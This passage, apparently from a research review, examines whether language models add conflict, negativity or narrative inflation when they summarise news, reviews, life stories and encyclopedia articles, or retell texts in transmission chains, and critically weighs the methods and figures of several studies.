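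Fine-tuning on XSum (further training on BBC articles and their opening sentences) was associated with lower framing rates. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is about 8 to 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning presumably teaches a model to imitate the BBC's style, including how often the BBC uses framing. The drop suggests that training can reduce heavy framing.

Length could explain part of these differences. The framed texts averaged 147 words and the unframed ones 83, both strangely long for a task where the human answer is one sentence (the BBC's sentence about the meat has 19 words). Some systems evidently wrote whole paragraphs. Pastorino and Moosavi found only a weak correlation between length and framing, 0.19, and concluded that length is not the whole explanation. But they did not compare summaries of equal length, and a model fine-tuned on XSum has probably learned to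 stop after one sentence.

### What the calibration does to the numbers

Because the jury makes mistakes, Pastorino and Moosavi did not rely on its labels directly. In the sample of 320, the expert agreed with 77.8 per cent of the jury's "framed" labels. The expert also found framing in 16.3 per cent of the summaries that the jury had called "not framed". Each of the 15,499 summaries therefore counts as either 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary, depending on its label, and a system's framing rate is the average of these values:

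calibrated rate = 0.778 × (share labelled framed) + 0.163 × (share labelled not framed)

The formula would give a system 16.3 per cent if the jury found no framing in any of its summaries, and 77.8 per cent if the jury found framing in all of them. The difference between two systems' scores is therefore about 0.6 of the difference between the shares that the jury labelled as framed. The BBC's 53 per cent in politics means that the jury labelled about 60 per cent of those sentences as framed, and its 31 per cent in health and science means that the jury labelled about 24 per cent.

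The formula cannot change the order of the systems, since a system with more "framed" labels always gets a higher rate. Yet Pastorino and Moosavi mention that some systems in the middle of the ranking swap places when they leave out the weights. Something other than the published formula must cause this, perhaps rounding or the way they combined the two collections.

The same two weights almost certainly do not suit every system and topic, even if the jury is equally accurate on all of them. The first weight is the probability that a "framed" label is correct. This probability falls when framing is rare, because a larger share of the "framed" labels are then false alarms. The weights of 0.778 and 0.163 fit only a set of summaries in which framing is about as common as in the 320 that the expert checked.

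The size of the problem can be estimated. Together, the two weights and the kappa imply that the jury recognised about 80 per cent of the framed summaries and wrongly flagged about 18 per cent of the others. If those error rates held for every system, FIFO's formula would give these results:

| True share framed | Share the jury labels framed | Rate after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 31% |
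| 50% | 49% | 46% |
| 90% | 74% | 62% |

A true difference of 80 points comes out as about 30. On this assumption, the epidemiologists' correction, which subtracts the false positive rate and then divides, would be better. It would put the BBC's writers at roughly 10 per cent framed in health and science and 67 per cent in politics, instead of 31 and 53. These figures are rough because each of FIFO's weights has a margin of error of about six points, but they suggest that FIFO understates the differences between writers, including how far the larger models exceed the BBC.

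That conclusion depends on the jury making the same mistakes on sentences by journalists and by each system, which it may not do. Experts checked 320 summaries, all written by models, so their labels don't show how the jury treats the journalists' sentences used as baselines. The labels cover only about 12 summaries per system, too few to show whether the jury misjudges some systems more than others. Language models also tend to mistake emotional wording for framing, so the jury could wrongly flag more sentences from a system with a livelier style.

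Suppose that half of a model's sentences and half of the BBC's are unframed, and that the jury wrongly flags 28 per cent of the model's unframed sentences but only 18 per cent of the BBC's. The calibrated rates would then differ by about 3 points, even though the model and the BBC framed equally often. A bias of that size is too small to explain the effect of fine-tuning, but it could lift a model's rate just above the human baseline. An expert could determine whether the jury has such a bias by labelling a few hundred of the BBC's sentences and a few hundred from each of two or three large models.

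### Framing above the human rate is not invented conflict

FIFO compares each system's rate with the BBC's, but a framed summary may have taken its frame from the article. The South African article may itself have described a growing scandal, in which case the system repeated a judgment that the BBC's writer left out of the opening sentence. Confirming this would require checking the article. A model that exceeds the human baseline is summarizing differently from the BBC's writers, but not necessarily inventing anything. The BBC isn't a neutral standard either, since its writers framed about half of the political stories by FIFO's count.

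A yes-or-no label also doesn't show which frame a summary uses. The sentence about the meat scandal is dramatic and negative, but it contains no opponents, so a coder would answer "no" to both the disagreement question and the two-sides question. The extra framing could be conflict, but it could equally be blame, alarm or excitement about a breakthrough, and in health and science news, alarm and excitement seem more likely than conflict. FIFO is good evidence that many larger models interpreted the news more than BBC journalists did, but weak evidence that they added conflict.

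The systems are also old. All the summaries come from collections published in 2024, so the versions of GPT-4 and Claude are several generations behind, and some of the other models date from 2019 and 2020. Few people now use BART or GPT-2 to summarise the news. The finding about training seems more reliable than the ranking of particular models, so it is the part of FIFO most likely to hold for newer systems, but today's models may not frame as much as GPT-4 did in these tests.

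### When the source and the summary differ in sentiment

Alessa and colleagues at the University of California San Diego had four models summarise each of 1,000 interviews broadcast by CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then classified every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. They counted a "framing change" when a summary's label differed from its source's, but "sentiment change" would be a better name because the labels measure valence.

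The figures for individual models below come from the paper's first version (July 2025). They show the percentage of all interviews whose label changed. The last column shows how much the share of negative texts rose or fell overall, including the few that switched directly between positive and negative.

| Model | Any change | Neutral to negative | Negative to neutral | Net change in negative share |
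|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 8.6% | 11.2% | −2.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 8.0% | 8.9% | −1.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% | −2.2 points |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 7.3% | 13.1% | −6.4 points |

All four models' summaries were slightly less negative overall than the interviews, but between 7 and 9 per cent of the interviews went from neutral to negative, a change the totals don't show. The share among neutral interviews must be higher, because the table counts all interviews. If half of the 1,000 interviews were neutral, GPT-3.5-turbo's 8.6 per cent would mean that about one neutral interview in six had a negative summary.

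The models did not show a general bias towards negative sentiment. When they summarised Amazon reviews, fewer than 1 per cent of the summaries went from neutral to negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6 to 7 per cent for three of the models and 21 per cent for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Overall, Phi-3-mini changed the sentiment of 34.5 per cent of reviews, and the others changed 14.5 to 16 per cent.

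Some of these changes are probably mistakes by the classifier. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews, it classified 92 per cent correctly. If its mistakes on a source and its summary were unrelated, about 15 per cent of pairs would get different labels even if every summary preserved the sentiment perfectly. That is close to the 14.5 to 16 per cent reported for three of the models on reviews. The mistakes are unlikely to be wholly unrelated, since reviews that are hard to classify tend to have summaries that are too, and some customers give stars that don't match their words. Even so, the true rate of change in reviews could be well below the published one.

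Alessa and colleagues checked the classifier's accuracy only on reviews, not on interviews. An interview with several speakers is probably harder to label than one customer's opinion of a tablet. A classifier that labelled borderline texts inconsistently would also produce movement in both directions between neutral and negative. The study also has no human baseline. If people's summaries of the same interviews changed category 20 per cent of the time, the models' 22 to 26 per cent would look unremarkable.

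The paper's example of a changed label shows how hard the labels are to interpret. A customer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and customisation but complains about storage, connection problems, speakers and battery life, and returns it. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it as negative. The summary leaves out some praise, including the remark that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time, but it invents no complaints. The review itself could reasonably have been classified as negative, since the customer was disappointed and returned the tablet.

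A summary of an interview can also be more negative than the interview itself without adding anything. Suppose a presenter and a hydrologist joke about the weather, discuss a flood for five minutes and thank each other warmly. The full transcript might count as neutral. A summary that keeps only the flood would count as negative, though most readers would call it a good summary.

Selective coverage is another possibility, since the summaries resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than the middle or the end. By the paper's measure, 4 to 6 per cent of the interview summaries leaned clearly towards the beginning. This effect is small but could matter for conflict in particular. If two guests begin by disagreeing and end by finding common ground, a summary weighted towards the opening would omit their eventual agreement. Alessa and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

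The published version, presented in December 2025, has a new title, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested five model families and found that sentiment changed in 26.42 per cent of cases on average, compared with 21.86 per cent in the July version. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a UC San Diego news item about the published paper, lists a larger model, Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, among those tested. The average depends on which models are tested, and Phi-3-mini alone raised the July figure, so the difference does not show that models got worse between the two versions.

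The published version adds an experiment on readers. People were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. In the July tests the models mostly toned down positive reviews, so one might have expected the opposite. A sentiment label on a summary is evidently a poor guide to what readers will do with it, at least in shopping. (Alessa and colleagues also tested 18 ways to reduce these changes.)

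Models can also remove a slant that the source has. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) treats the loss of a journalist's morally charged wording as a fault in a summary and proposes a way to preserve that wording. FIFO would probably score a summary without the wording as an improvement because it would contain less framing, but Alessa and colleagues' method would count the summary as an error if the sentiment label changed. Which assessment is right depends on whether the charged wording was the reporter's opinion or a fair description of the event.

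Neither FIFO nor the San Diego study gives an introduction rate for conflict, but researchers could measure one using their material. Coders could answer the disagreement question and the two-sides question for the XSum articles, the BBC's opening sentences and the 27 systems' summaries, all of which already exist. Health and science would be the best place to start, because neutral articles should be more common there than in politics. The coders would have to read each article without its opening sentence, since XSum removes that sentence from the text given to the systems. Otherwise, they might find a disagreement that appears only in that sentence and wrongly conclude that a system removed it.

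### AI assistants answering questions about the news

Many people ask chatbots what has happened and never paste in an article. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the Reuters Institute's survey for 2026, in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, examined the quality of such answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

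In its press release, EBU (2025) reported that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 per cent had serious problems with sourcing and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes in its account of the study that 81 per cent of the answers had some fault when minor ones are included. ASIS also reports that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37 per cent in the EBU study.

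EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the full report, treats editorialization as a separate problem from inaccuracy and from confusing opinion with fact. Editorializing means adding one's own opinion or judgment to a report, so it is the study's closest category to intervention. But the headline figures do not isolate it. An answer can count among the 45 per cent because of a missing source or an invented feud, so that figure, the study's most quoted, is no evidence that assistants add conflict. The figures for sourcing and accuracy measure other faults. Even a rate for editorialization would include praise and moralising as well as added conflict.

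The journalists did find that some answers presented opinion or satire as fact, which could easily add conflict. For example, if a columnist writes that a minister has declared war on the civil service, an assistant that repeats this without attribution turns the columnist's figure of speech into a reported dispute. A careless coder might mark the answer as faithful because the words appear in the source, so coders need to check who makes a claim as well as whether the source contains it.

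Unlike a summariser of a given article, an assistant that answers a question also has to choose its sources, so Galtung and Ruge's selection hypothesis applies to it as well as their distortion hypothesis. An assistant could summarise every page accurately and still make a calm subject look contentious by drawing on the angriest coverage it found. To detect that, a researcher would have to compare the answer with all the coverage available at the time, not only the pages the assistant cites.

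## Summaries of life stories and biographies

People who tell their life stories have already chosen the events, decided which were turning points and explained what they meant. A summary that changes the emphasis can therefore misrepresent the person even if every event in it happened. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three language models summarise 154 such stories and compared the summaries with the original interviews. The researchers measured wording, emotion, themes and stereotypes, not conflict, but one of their examples is a clear case of invented hostility.

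### The interviews and the models

The stories come from a study in which psychologists interviewed American adults every year for nine years, starting in 2008. In the first year, interviewers asked each person to think of their life as a book or novel, describe its main chapters and give a plot summary. The answers averaged about 3,000 words. Nearly two thirds of the participants were women, 57 per cent were white and 43 per cent were Black.

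Nobody has put the transcripts online, so the models cannot have learned from them in training. The researchers also could not send the private transcripts to commercial services, so they ran three small open models on secure computers: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model summarised every story five times. The researchers prompted it to write five to seven sentences on the question "How does this person find meaning in life?", followed by a list of the person's core values. In a second round, they also included the person's race and gender in the prompt.

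Software then scored the words in each summary and transcript. One dictionary counts words in categories such as family or leisure. Another rates words for valence, for arousal (how excited they are) and for dominance (how powerful they are). A third tool estimates how warm and how competent a text makes someone sound. For each story, the researchers calculated the change as:

change = 2 × (summary score − transcript score) ÷ (|summary score| + |transcript score|)

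If family words make up 2 per cent of a transcript and 4 per cent of its summary, the change score is 2 × (4 − 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67. Most scores rose, but Subbiah and colleagues point out that this may only be because summaries are denser than speech. Summaries drop fillers such as "well" and "you know", so almost any category of meaningful words takes up a larger share of the text. A rise in emotional words therefore doesn't prove that a model made someone's life story more emotional.

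Three psychology researchers (a doctoral student and two undergraduates) also read eight of the interviews in full. They rated the summaries for accuracy, warmth and stereotypes, and for how competent the person seemed. Their written comments are the most useful part of the study on conflict.

### What the summaries added and left out

A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive encounters with white people. In one summary, the model replaced this lack of contact with a "hatred for white people". A coder would probably answer "yes" to the disagreement question for the summary and "no" for that part of the interview.

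Another man described doing well at school and later becoming addicted, which he linked to his family. A model's summary described his entire life as having revolved around addiction. That sentence is bleaker than his own account because it omits his early success and his explanation of what went wrong, but it doesn't add conflict because it mentions no opponent.

The psychology researchers complained more consistently about the opposite fault, which was leaving out or playing down painful events. Summaries of one interview repeatedly left out a brother's death. Another interviewee's father had been murdered in dramatic circumstances, and the model reported the murder as a plain fact. A woman talked at length about being molested as a child, and the summary did not mention it, possibly because safety training had taught the model to avoid the subject. Subbiah and colleagues concluded that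 the models shifted towards an overly positive framing that did not match people's own experience.

The researchers give no figures for how often this happened. They had planned to ask the raters about omissions, but dropped those questions because the raters mistakenly believed the summaries covered the whole interview and not only the life chapters. After removing the comments affected by this mistake, they still found the complaint common.

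Both faults appear in a sample summary by Llama-8B, which the paper prints next to one by a human writer. In the human summary, a woman who went to a Catholic school learned about sex from her friends and felt unnerved and disbelieving. In Llama-8B's version, she "faced challenges in learning about the facts of life, but eventually thrived". The model turned an awkward childhood memory into a small story of struggle and recovery. It also left out her brothers' severe health problems, her parents' struggles with money, a job she turned down because the training overwhelmed her, and a break-up with her future husband.

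### How much the prompt explains

The models most often listed resilience, family and personal growth as themes. Subbiah and colleagues connect this with the positive endings that models tend to give invented stories. The prompt is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern, because asking how someone finds meaning in life assumes that they do, and a list of core values is more likely to include resilience than resentment. The study did not include a plain request for a summary, so it can't separate the models' habits from the effect of the prompt.

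The interviewees may also have described their lives as stories of growth, especially since the interviewer had asked them for a plot. The researchers acknowledge that the theme counts reflect both what people said and the models' tendencies. Human summaries written to the same prompt would have helped, because a psychologist writing seven sentences might also have chosen resilience and family. Any writer condensing about 3,000 words has to leave out a lot, but it is strange to omit a brother's death from a life story.

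The raters' scores are only moderately reliable. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. When the researchers counted only whether a score was positive or negative, agreement rose to 74 per cent and kappa to 0.49.

All three models date from 2024 and were small even then. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that larger models may be more biased, because the raters noticed the fewest stereotypes in the smallest model's summaries. That evidence is thin, since it comes from only eight interviews and compares a model with 3 billion parameters to models with 7 or 8 billion. We can infer little from it about the far larger models of late 2026. But neither the prompt nor the length limit excuses "hatred for white people", because a question about meaning doesn't call for a hostile feeling that the person never expressed.

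### Struggle without an opponent

A story of struggle and growth needs no opponent, so it is not a conflict frame. The word "resilience", for example, implies that someone has overcome adversity, but the adversity can be an illness, a lack of money or the person's own doubts.

A model might summarise the invented biography of Lena Hartmann, the town planner, as "After years of setbacks, Hartmann found her true calling as a teacher." The biography mentions neither setbacks nor a calling, so the sentence is narrative inflation. A study limited to conflict frames would miss it, because a coder would answer "no" to both the disagreement question and the two-sides question.

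The same pattern can also hide real conflict. If a woman describes years of fighting with her husband and the summary mentions "a difficult period that taught her self-reliance", the summary keeps the struggle but leaves out the husband. That pair of source and summary would add to the removal rate. A model that tends strongly towards growth stories could dramatise uneventful lives and understate the conflict in quarrelsome ones, which may be one reason studies of added drama and studies of muted emotion seem to contradict each other.

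### Differences by race and gender

The study's best test of bias is its second round, which used the same interview but added one sentence to the prompt about the person's race and gender. When that sentence identified the person as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or growth among his values, which make up the second half of the struggle-and-growth story. Llama-8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and Llama-3B listed perseverance less often for Black women.

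Some of these shifts could be due to chance. Twenty themes, four groups and three models make 240 comparisons, and about 12 of them would look significant at the 95 per cent confidence level even if the extra sentence had no effect. The result for Black men is harder to attribute to chance because it recurred in every model, although it combines several similar labels.

In the first round, where the prompt did not mention race or gender, the word scores also differed between groups. Summaries raised valence, or positivity, most clearly for white men. They raised warmth for Black men and competence for white men, in line with familiar stereotypes. Human raters, however, generally rated white people and women as both warmer and more competent. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the software measured the change from the transcript while the raters judged competence from the summary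 alone.

The raters found racial stereotypes only in summaries about Black interviewees, and more gender stereotypes about men than about women. These findings rest on very few judgments. For Black interviewees, the three models' average scores for racial stereotypes were 0.21, 0.08 and 0.21. Those scores correspond to two, one and two reports of a stereotype, given four Black interviewees with two or three raters each, and assuming that raters saw one summary per model. Five reports justify concern but are too few to estimate a rate. Future studies of added conflict should check whether the introduction rate depends on who the subject is, because an average across all subjects could hide that a model adds hostility mainly to summaries of Black people's lives.

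### What Wikipedia's editors have noticed

Language models should be less likely to dramatise an encyclopedia biography than a life story, since an encyclopedia biography doesn't call for a plot. Wikipedia's volunteers have still found plenty of inflated writing in articles they attribute to language models. They have a practical reason to recognise the style, because English Wikipedia has prohibited editors from using these models to generate or rewrite articles since March 2026, with a few exceptions. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists common features of the style, with examples from real articles and drafts.

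One of these habits is inflating a subject's significance. A 2024 version of the article on Catalonia's statistical institute described its founding as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". In the editors' example for biographies, the inventor of the first train-coupling device might become "a revolutionary titan of industry", which leaves out the invention that made the person worth an article.

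A few of the habits come closer to conflict. Models often place a subject within broader debates, attribute opinions to unnamed critics, or present the view of one or two sources as widely held. A 2025 version of the article on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, said that a statement criticising cross-border terrorism without naming Pakistan was "widely interpreted as aimed at Islamabad", citing a single Indian newspaper. In an article on Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines, a sentence about the Spanish spelling of the town's name led to a remark about "the enduring legacy of the community's resistance". A change of spelling is not evidence of resistance, although the quoted passage may omit some of the name's history.

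The editors also describe a formula for passages about challenges, which open with something like "Despite its success, the subject faces challenges" and end with vague praise or hopeful speculation. An article on Korattur, a neighbourhood in Chennai, India, listed "challenges typical of urban areas" and concluded that the place "continues to thrive". This is another struggle-and-growth story without an opponent. The editors stress that the sign is the rigid formula, not any mention of challenges, since many subjects do face them.

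These observations come from experienced readers and don't measure how often models write this way. One group of volunteers compiled the guide, which the wider Wikipedia community has not reviewed, and they describe its contents as observations, not rules. Editors notice text that looks artificial but may not notice a plain, accurate paragraph written by a model. People also write with these habits, which is how the models learned them. The habits also change, and in October 2026 the editors' list of the most common signs in new AI text included stray formatting codes, disclaimers about sources and vague phrases such as "associated with", but not inflated claims of significance. The editors also find that newer models praise more subtly than GPT-4 did.

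### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, allows a more systematic comparison. xAI's language model, Grok, produces the articles, and many of them adapt or copy Wikipedia's, so researchers can compare two biographies of the same person. However, xAI presents Grokipedia as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, and its instructions to Grok may have shaped the articles as much as the model did, which makes it hard to isolate the model's own tendencies.

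*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring conflict. The researchers took 374 popular pages on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, many of them about people, and split each introduction into sentences. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to classify whether each sentence focused on disputes or controversies, "rather than merely mentioning them", and whether it praised someone or something. A page's score on each question was the share of these sentences marked "yes".

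Pages with more conflict in Wikipedia tended to have more in Grokipedia too. The correlation was 0.65 for geopolitics, 0.47 for conspiracy theories and 0.41 for American politics. These correlations don't show which encyclopedia had more conflict, because the correlation would be perfect even if Grokipedia had exactly twice as much on every page. On several pages about American politics, including those on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Pete Hegseth, Grokipedia had more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia. The paper's introduction describes Grokipedia's framing as "more conflict-oriented", but the paper's results do not support this.

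Hadad and colleagues also extracted statements about who did what to whom from the full articles and classified each as supportive, hostile or neutral. For the most frequently mentioned people and organisations, they calculated a balance:

balance = (supportive − hostile) ÷ (supportive + hostile)

More than three quarters of the people had nearly the same balance in both encyclopedias, which suggests that Grok seldom recast allies as enemies. The amount of conflict could still have changed, because someone with 30 supportive and 10 hostile links has the same balance, 0.5, as someone with 60 and 20.

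Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, saw the opposite tendency in two biographies. Grokipedia gave more prominence than Wikipedia to controversies about Keir Starmer, Britain's Labour prime minister, and Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman. Its introduction to Jayapal mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". The backlash was real, so Grokipedia emphasized a conflict rather than inventing one. Triedman and Mantzarlis chose these entries because they differed greatly from Wikipedia's, and they call the observation anecdotal. Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics were also less similar to Wikipedia's than its other articles were (an average similarity of 0.73 against 0.82), but a similarity score does not measure whether the rewriting added or removed conflict.

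In these examples, the politicians with more controversy are on the left and those with less are mostly on the right. A political slant would explain both findings without any general tendency towards conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. Four language models rated the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government around the world. They rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39 per cent of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7 per cent. Even Grok, one of the four, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. In both encyclopedias the bias more often favoured the politician, but Grokipedia was more favourable to the economic right and less favourable to supporters of gay rights.

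The judges differed widely in strictness, with Claude rating 25 per cent of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87 per cent. No human raters checked either of them. The direction of the gap between the encyclopedias is therefore more trustworthy than its size. The ratings measure favour and disfavour, not conflict, although there is an obvious reason for a flattering biography to say little about its subject's quarrels.

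A slant towards the right does not fit everything. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians, using a program that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republicans but only 53 per cent of Democrats. Voting records in Congress explained the difference. On a scale that runs roughly from −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative, the November data give:

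shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A conservative at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, and a liberal at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at about −0.3, which is why Democrats as a group barely moved. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, Jayapal's biography should have become more sympathetic, but it became more critical. Her entry dates from Grokipedia's first version, and xAI has since rewritten much of the site. The articles Vlahos and colleagues studied shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in the second. Hadad and colleagues also used the first version, so their conflict scores may no longer describe Grokipedia.

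One pair of sentences illustrates the stretching. Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill in April 2019 that prohibited abortion after the detection of a fetal heartbeat. Grokipedia reports the same event but begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program's estimate that the author supports conservatives was almost 0 for the Wikipedia sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. The added phrase frames the signing as an act of conviction but mentions no opponent or dispute. Koch and Posztos caution that their program cannot distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position. Even so, an encyclopedia that adds such phrases could make politics look more divided without adding a dispute to any single biography.

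Politicians have plenty of real disputes, so their biographies are a poor place to look for invented ones. Entries on actors or engineers would be better, but a researcher would have to check Grokipedia's own citations as well as Wikipedia's text. Triedman and Mantzarlis give an example from the biography of Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The biography's opening section lists the aftermath of a food contamination scandal among the "challenges" of his time in office, then adds that his government focused on recovery. The cited source is a public conversation in which someone asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. A coder who checked the citation would find that it supports the sentence.

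## Repeated retelling by models

A news story or a post may be rewritten several times before anyone reads it. Researchers imitate this with a transmission chain, in which one participant retells a text, the next retells that version without seeing the original, and so on. In their replication hypothesis, Galtung and Ruge predicted that distortions in the news would accumulate with each retelling.

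A chain can reveal a bias that is too small to see in one retelling. Suppose a model adds conflict to 1 per cent of the neutral texts it retells and removes it from 4 per cent of the texts that have it. After one retelling of 100 neutral texts, about one would contain conflict, which could easily be chance. If both rates stayed the same, about 8 would contain conflict after ten retellings and 20 after a hundred. The share eventually settles at:

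long-run share = introduction rate ÷ (introduction rate + removal rate)

The share of texts containing conflict settles at this level whether or not the originals contained any, so the end of a chain shows only the ratio of the introduction rate to the removal rate, not the size of either. With an introduction rate of 5 per cent and a removal rate of 45 per cent, only 10 per cent of the final texts would contain conflict, even though this model adds conflict five times as often as the first one. Real chains are less regular, because the first retelling often changes the most. The main experiments have measured emotion, certainty and surviving facts, not conflict itself.

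### What people favour

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised the method in 1932 with "The War of the Ghosts", a story foreign to his English participants. They shortened it and made it more familiar. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe named "ghosts", as Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. Once the story had a familiar form, later retellings changed it little.

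People also tend to keep bad news when they retell stories. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, negative emotional information had one of the largest advantages in transmission, while positive emotional information had none. The usual explanation, given in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, is that remembering bad news helps people avoid danger. *'A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts'* compares this tendency to the news value of bad news and describes an experiment in which ambiguous events became negative as people passed a story on.

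A single retelling can shift the balance of neutral, negative and positive statements. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, people read articles about the chemical triclosan and wrote a message to inform someone else. In the control group, neutral statements fell from 55 per cent of the total in the articles to 44 per cent in the messages, while negative statements rose from 36 to 43 per cent and positive ones from 9 to 13. People under acute stress added more positive statements than negative ones. These figures measure valence rather than conflict, but they show that people, too, change neutral material when they retell it.

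### A model that kept the bad news

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT (9 January 2023 version) material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to make each story shorter, omitting information if necessary, then repeated the request twice, each time on its latest summary. They ran five of these chains for each experiment, and coders recorded which pieces of the original survived.

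| Material | Content the model favoured | Compared with | Extra share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 points |
| A girl's flight to Australia | Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| A student's life | Social information, such as an affair with a professor | Other information, such as the weather | 32 points |
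| Consumer reports, for example on running shoes | Warnings of harm | Other statements | 52 points |
| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically strange details | Other details | 8 points |

The very large preference for warnings may reflect the task, which was to help a friend who wanted to buy the product. It is more important for the friend to know that the strap can cause sprained ankles than that the fabric may smell.

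Most of these results concern selection. The coders measured which conflict and bad news the model passed on, not how much it added.

Ambiguous details are the exception. In the flight story, a man takes an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such details negatively, as people had. If the man becomes a thief, the retelling has a culprit and a victim, whereas the source left open whether there were any. This is the closest any of the five experiments comes to added conflict, though a coder might still answer "no" to the disagreement question because a theft is not a disagreement.

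ChatGPT also kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. The gossip was mostly negative, so this may reflect the same bias toward bad news.

Most of the change came in the first step, so a single request for a summary produces most of the effect. But the evidence is narrow, because most of the experiments used only one story.

### The same stories retold by people and by ChatGPT

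Breithaupt and colleagues compared people and an early ChatGPT on the same 116 short stories, which their writers had meant to be happy, mildly happy, mildly sad or sad. Every story went through three successive retellings by different people and three by ChatGPT, with the same instructions. ChatGPT condensed the story in its first retelling and changed little after that. People kept inventing, and 55 to 60 per cent of the words and concepts in each of their retellings were new. Even so, readers' ratings of the stories' emotion stayed stable in both kinds of chain. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, an earlier study of human chains, similarly found that people preserved surprise even when they changed the facts.

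In the example that Breithaupt and colleagues print, human retellers invented a quarrel. The original story describes a lonely old man whose wife is often in another town, caring for their grandchild. He likes to talk politics with his neighbours, who make polite excuses. The first person to retell the story garbled the part about politics. The second, apparently trying to make sense of it, wrote that the couple argue about politics so much that the wife prefers to be with her grandson. In the third retelling, the couple "fight over politics".

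None of ChatGPT's versions mentions a quarrel. They even lose the mild friction in the original by stating the neighbours' excuse, that they have work to do, as fact.

One example can't show how often either thing happens, and the comparison is uneven because people wrote from memory while ChatGPT had the text of the story. But the example is a good reason not to assume that human writers add less conflict than models do.

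### Drift towards stable end points

In longer chains, texts that start out very different can end up alike. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. They asked the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each measure they fitted a straight line:

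final score = a + b × initial score

Differences between the starting texts' scores survive in full if b is 1 and disappear if b is 0. For values in between, applying the line repeatedly moves every score towards a ÷ (1 − b), and each application removes a fraction 1 − b of the remaining distance. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, for example, texts that start at 0 and 1 finish the chain at 0.3 and 0.7, and further chains would bring both closer to 0.5.

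Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity changed little when the models only rephrased the text, but looser instructions led to more positive text. These results provide little evidence about conflict, which is often expressed politely.

Facts can also change when models retell a text repeatedly. In an experiment described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed articles in different styles. The more times an article was rewritten, the fewer questions about the original could be answered correctly from the new version. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortions also build up when models translate a text back and forth.

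### A hundred retellings of a news article

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100 chains of 100 steps each for every starting text, all using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step the model saw only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts "with the next AI agent". In a final step, the model wrote a version for a human reader.

One starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The article itself contains disagreement. The council approved the plan by six votes to three, and Robert Tran, a councilman who voted against it, called the timeline unrealistic and warned of cost overruns, citing a parks project that had gone 40 per cent over budget.

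An average of 8.8 of the 26 details the researchers tracked survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, while the vote count survived in 30 per cent of them. Half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one step, and half of the quotations were gone within about three.

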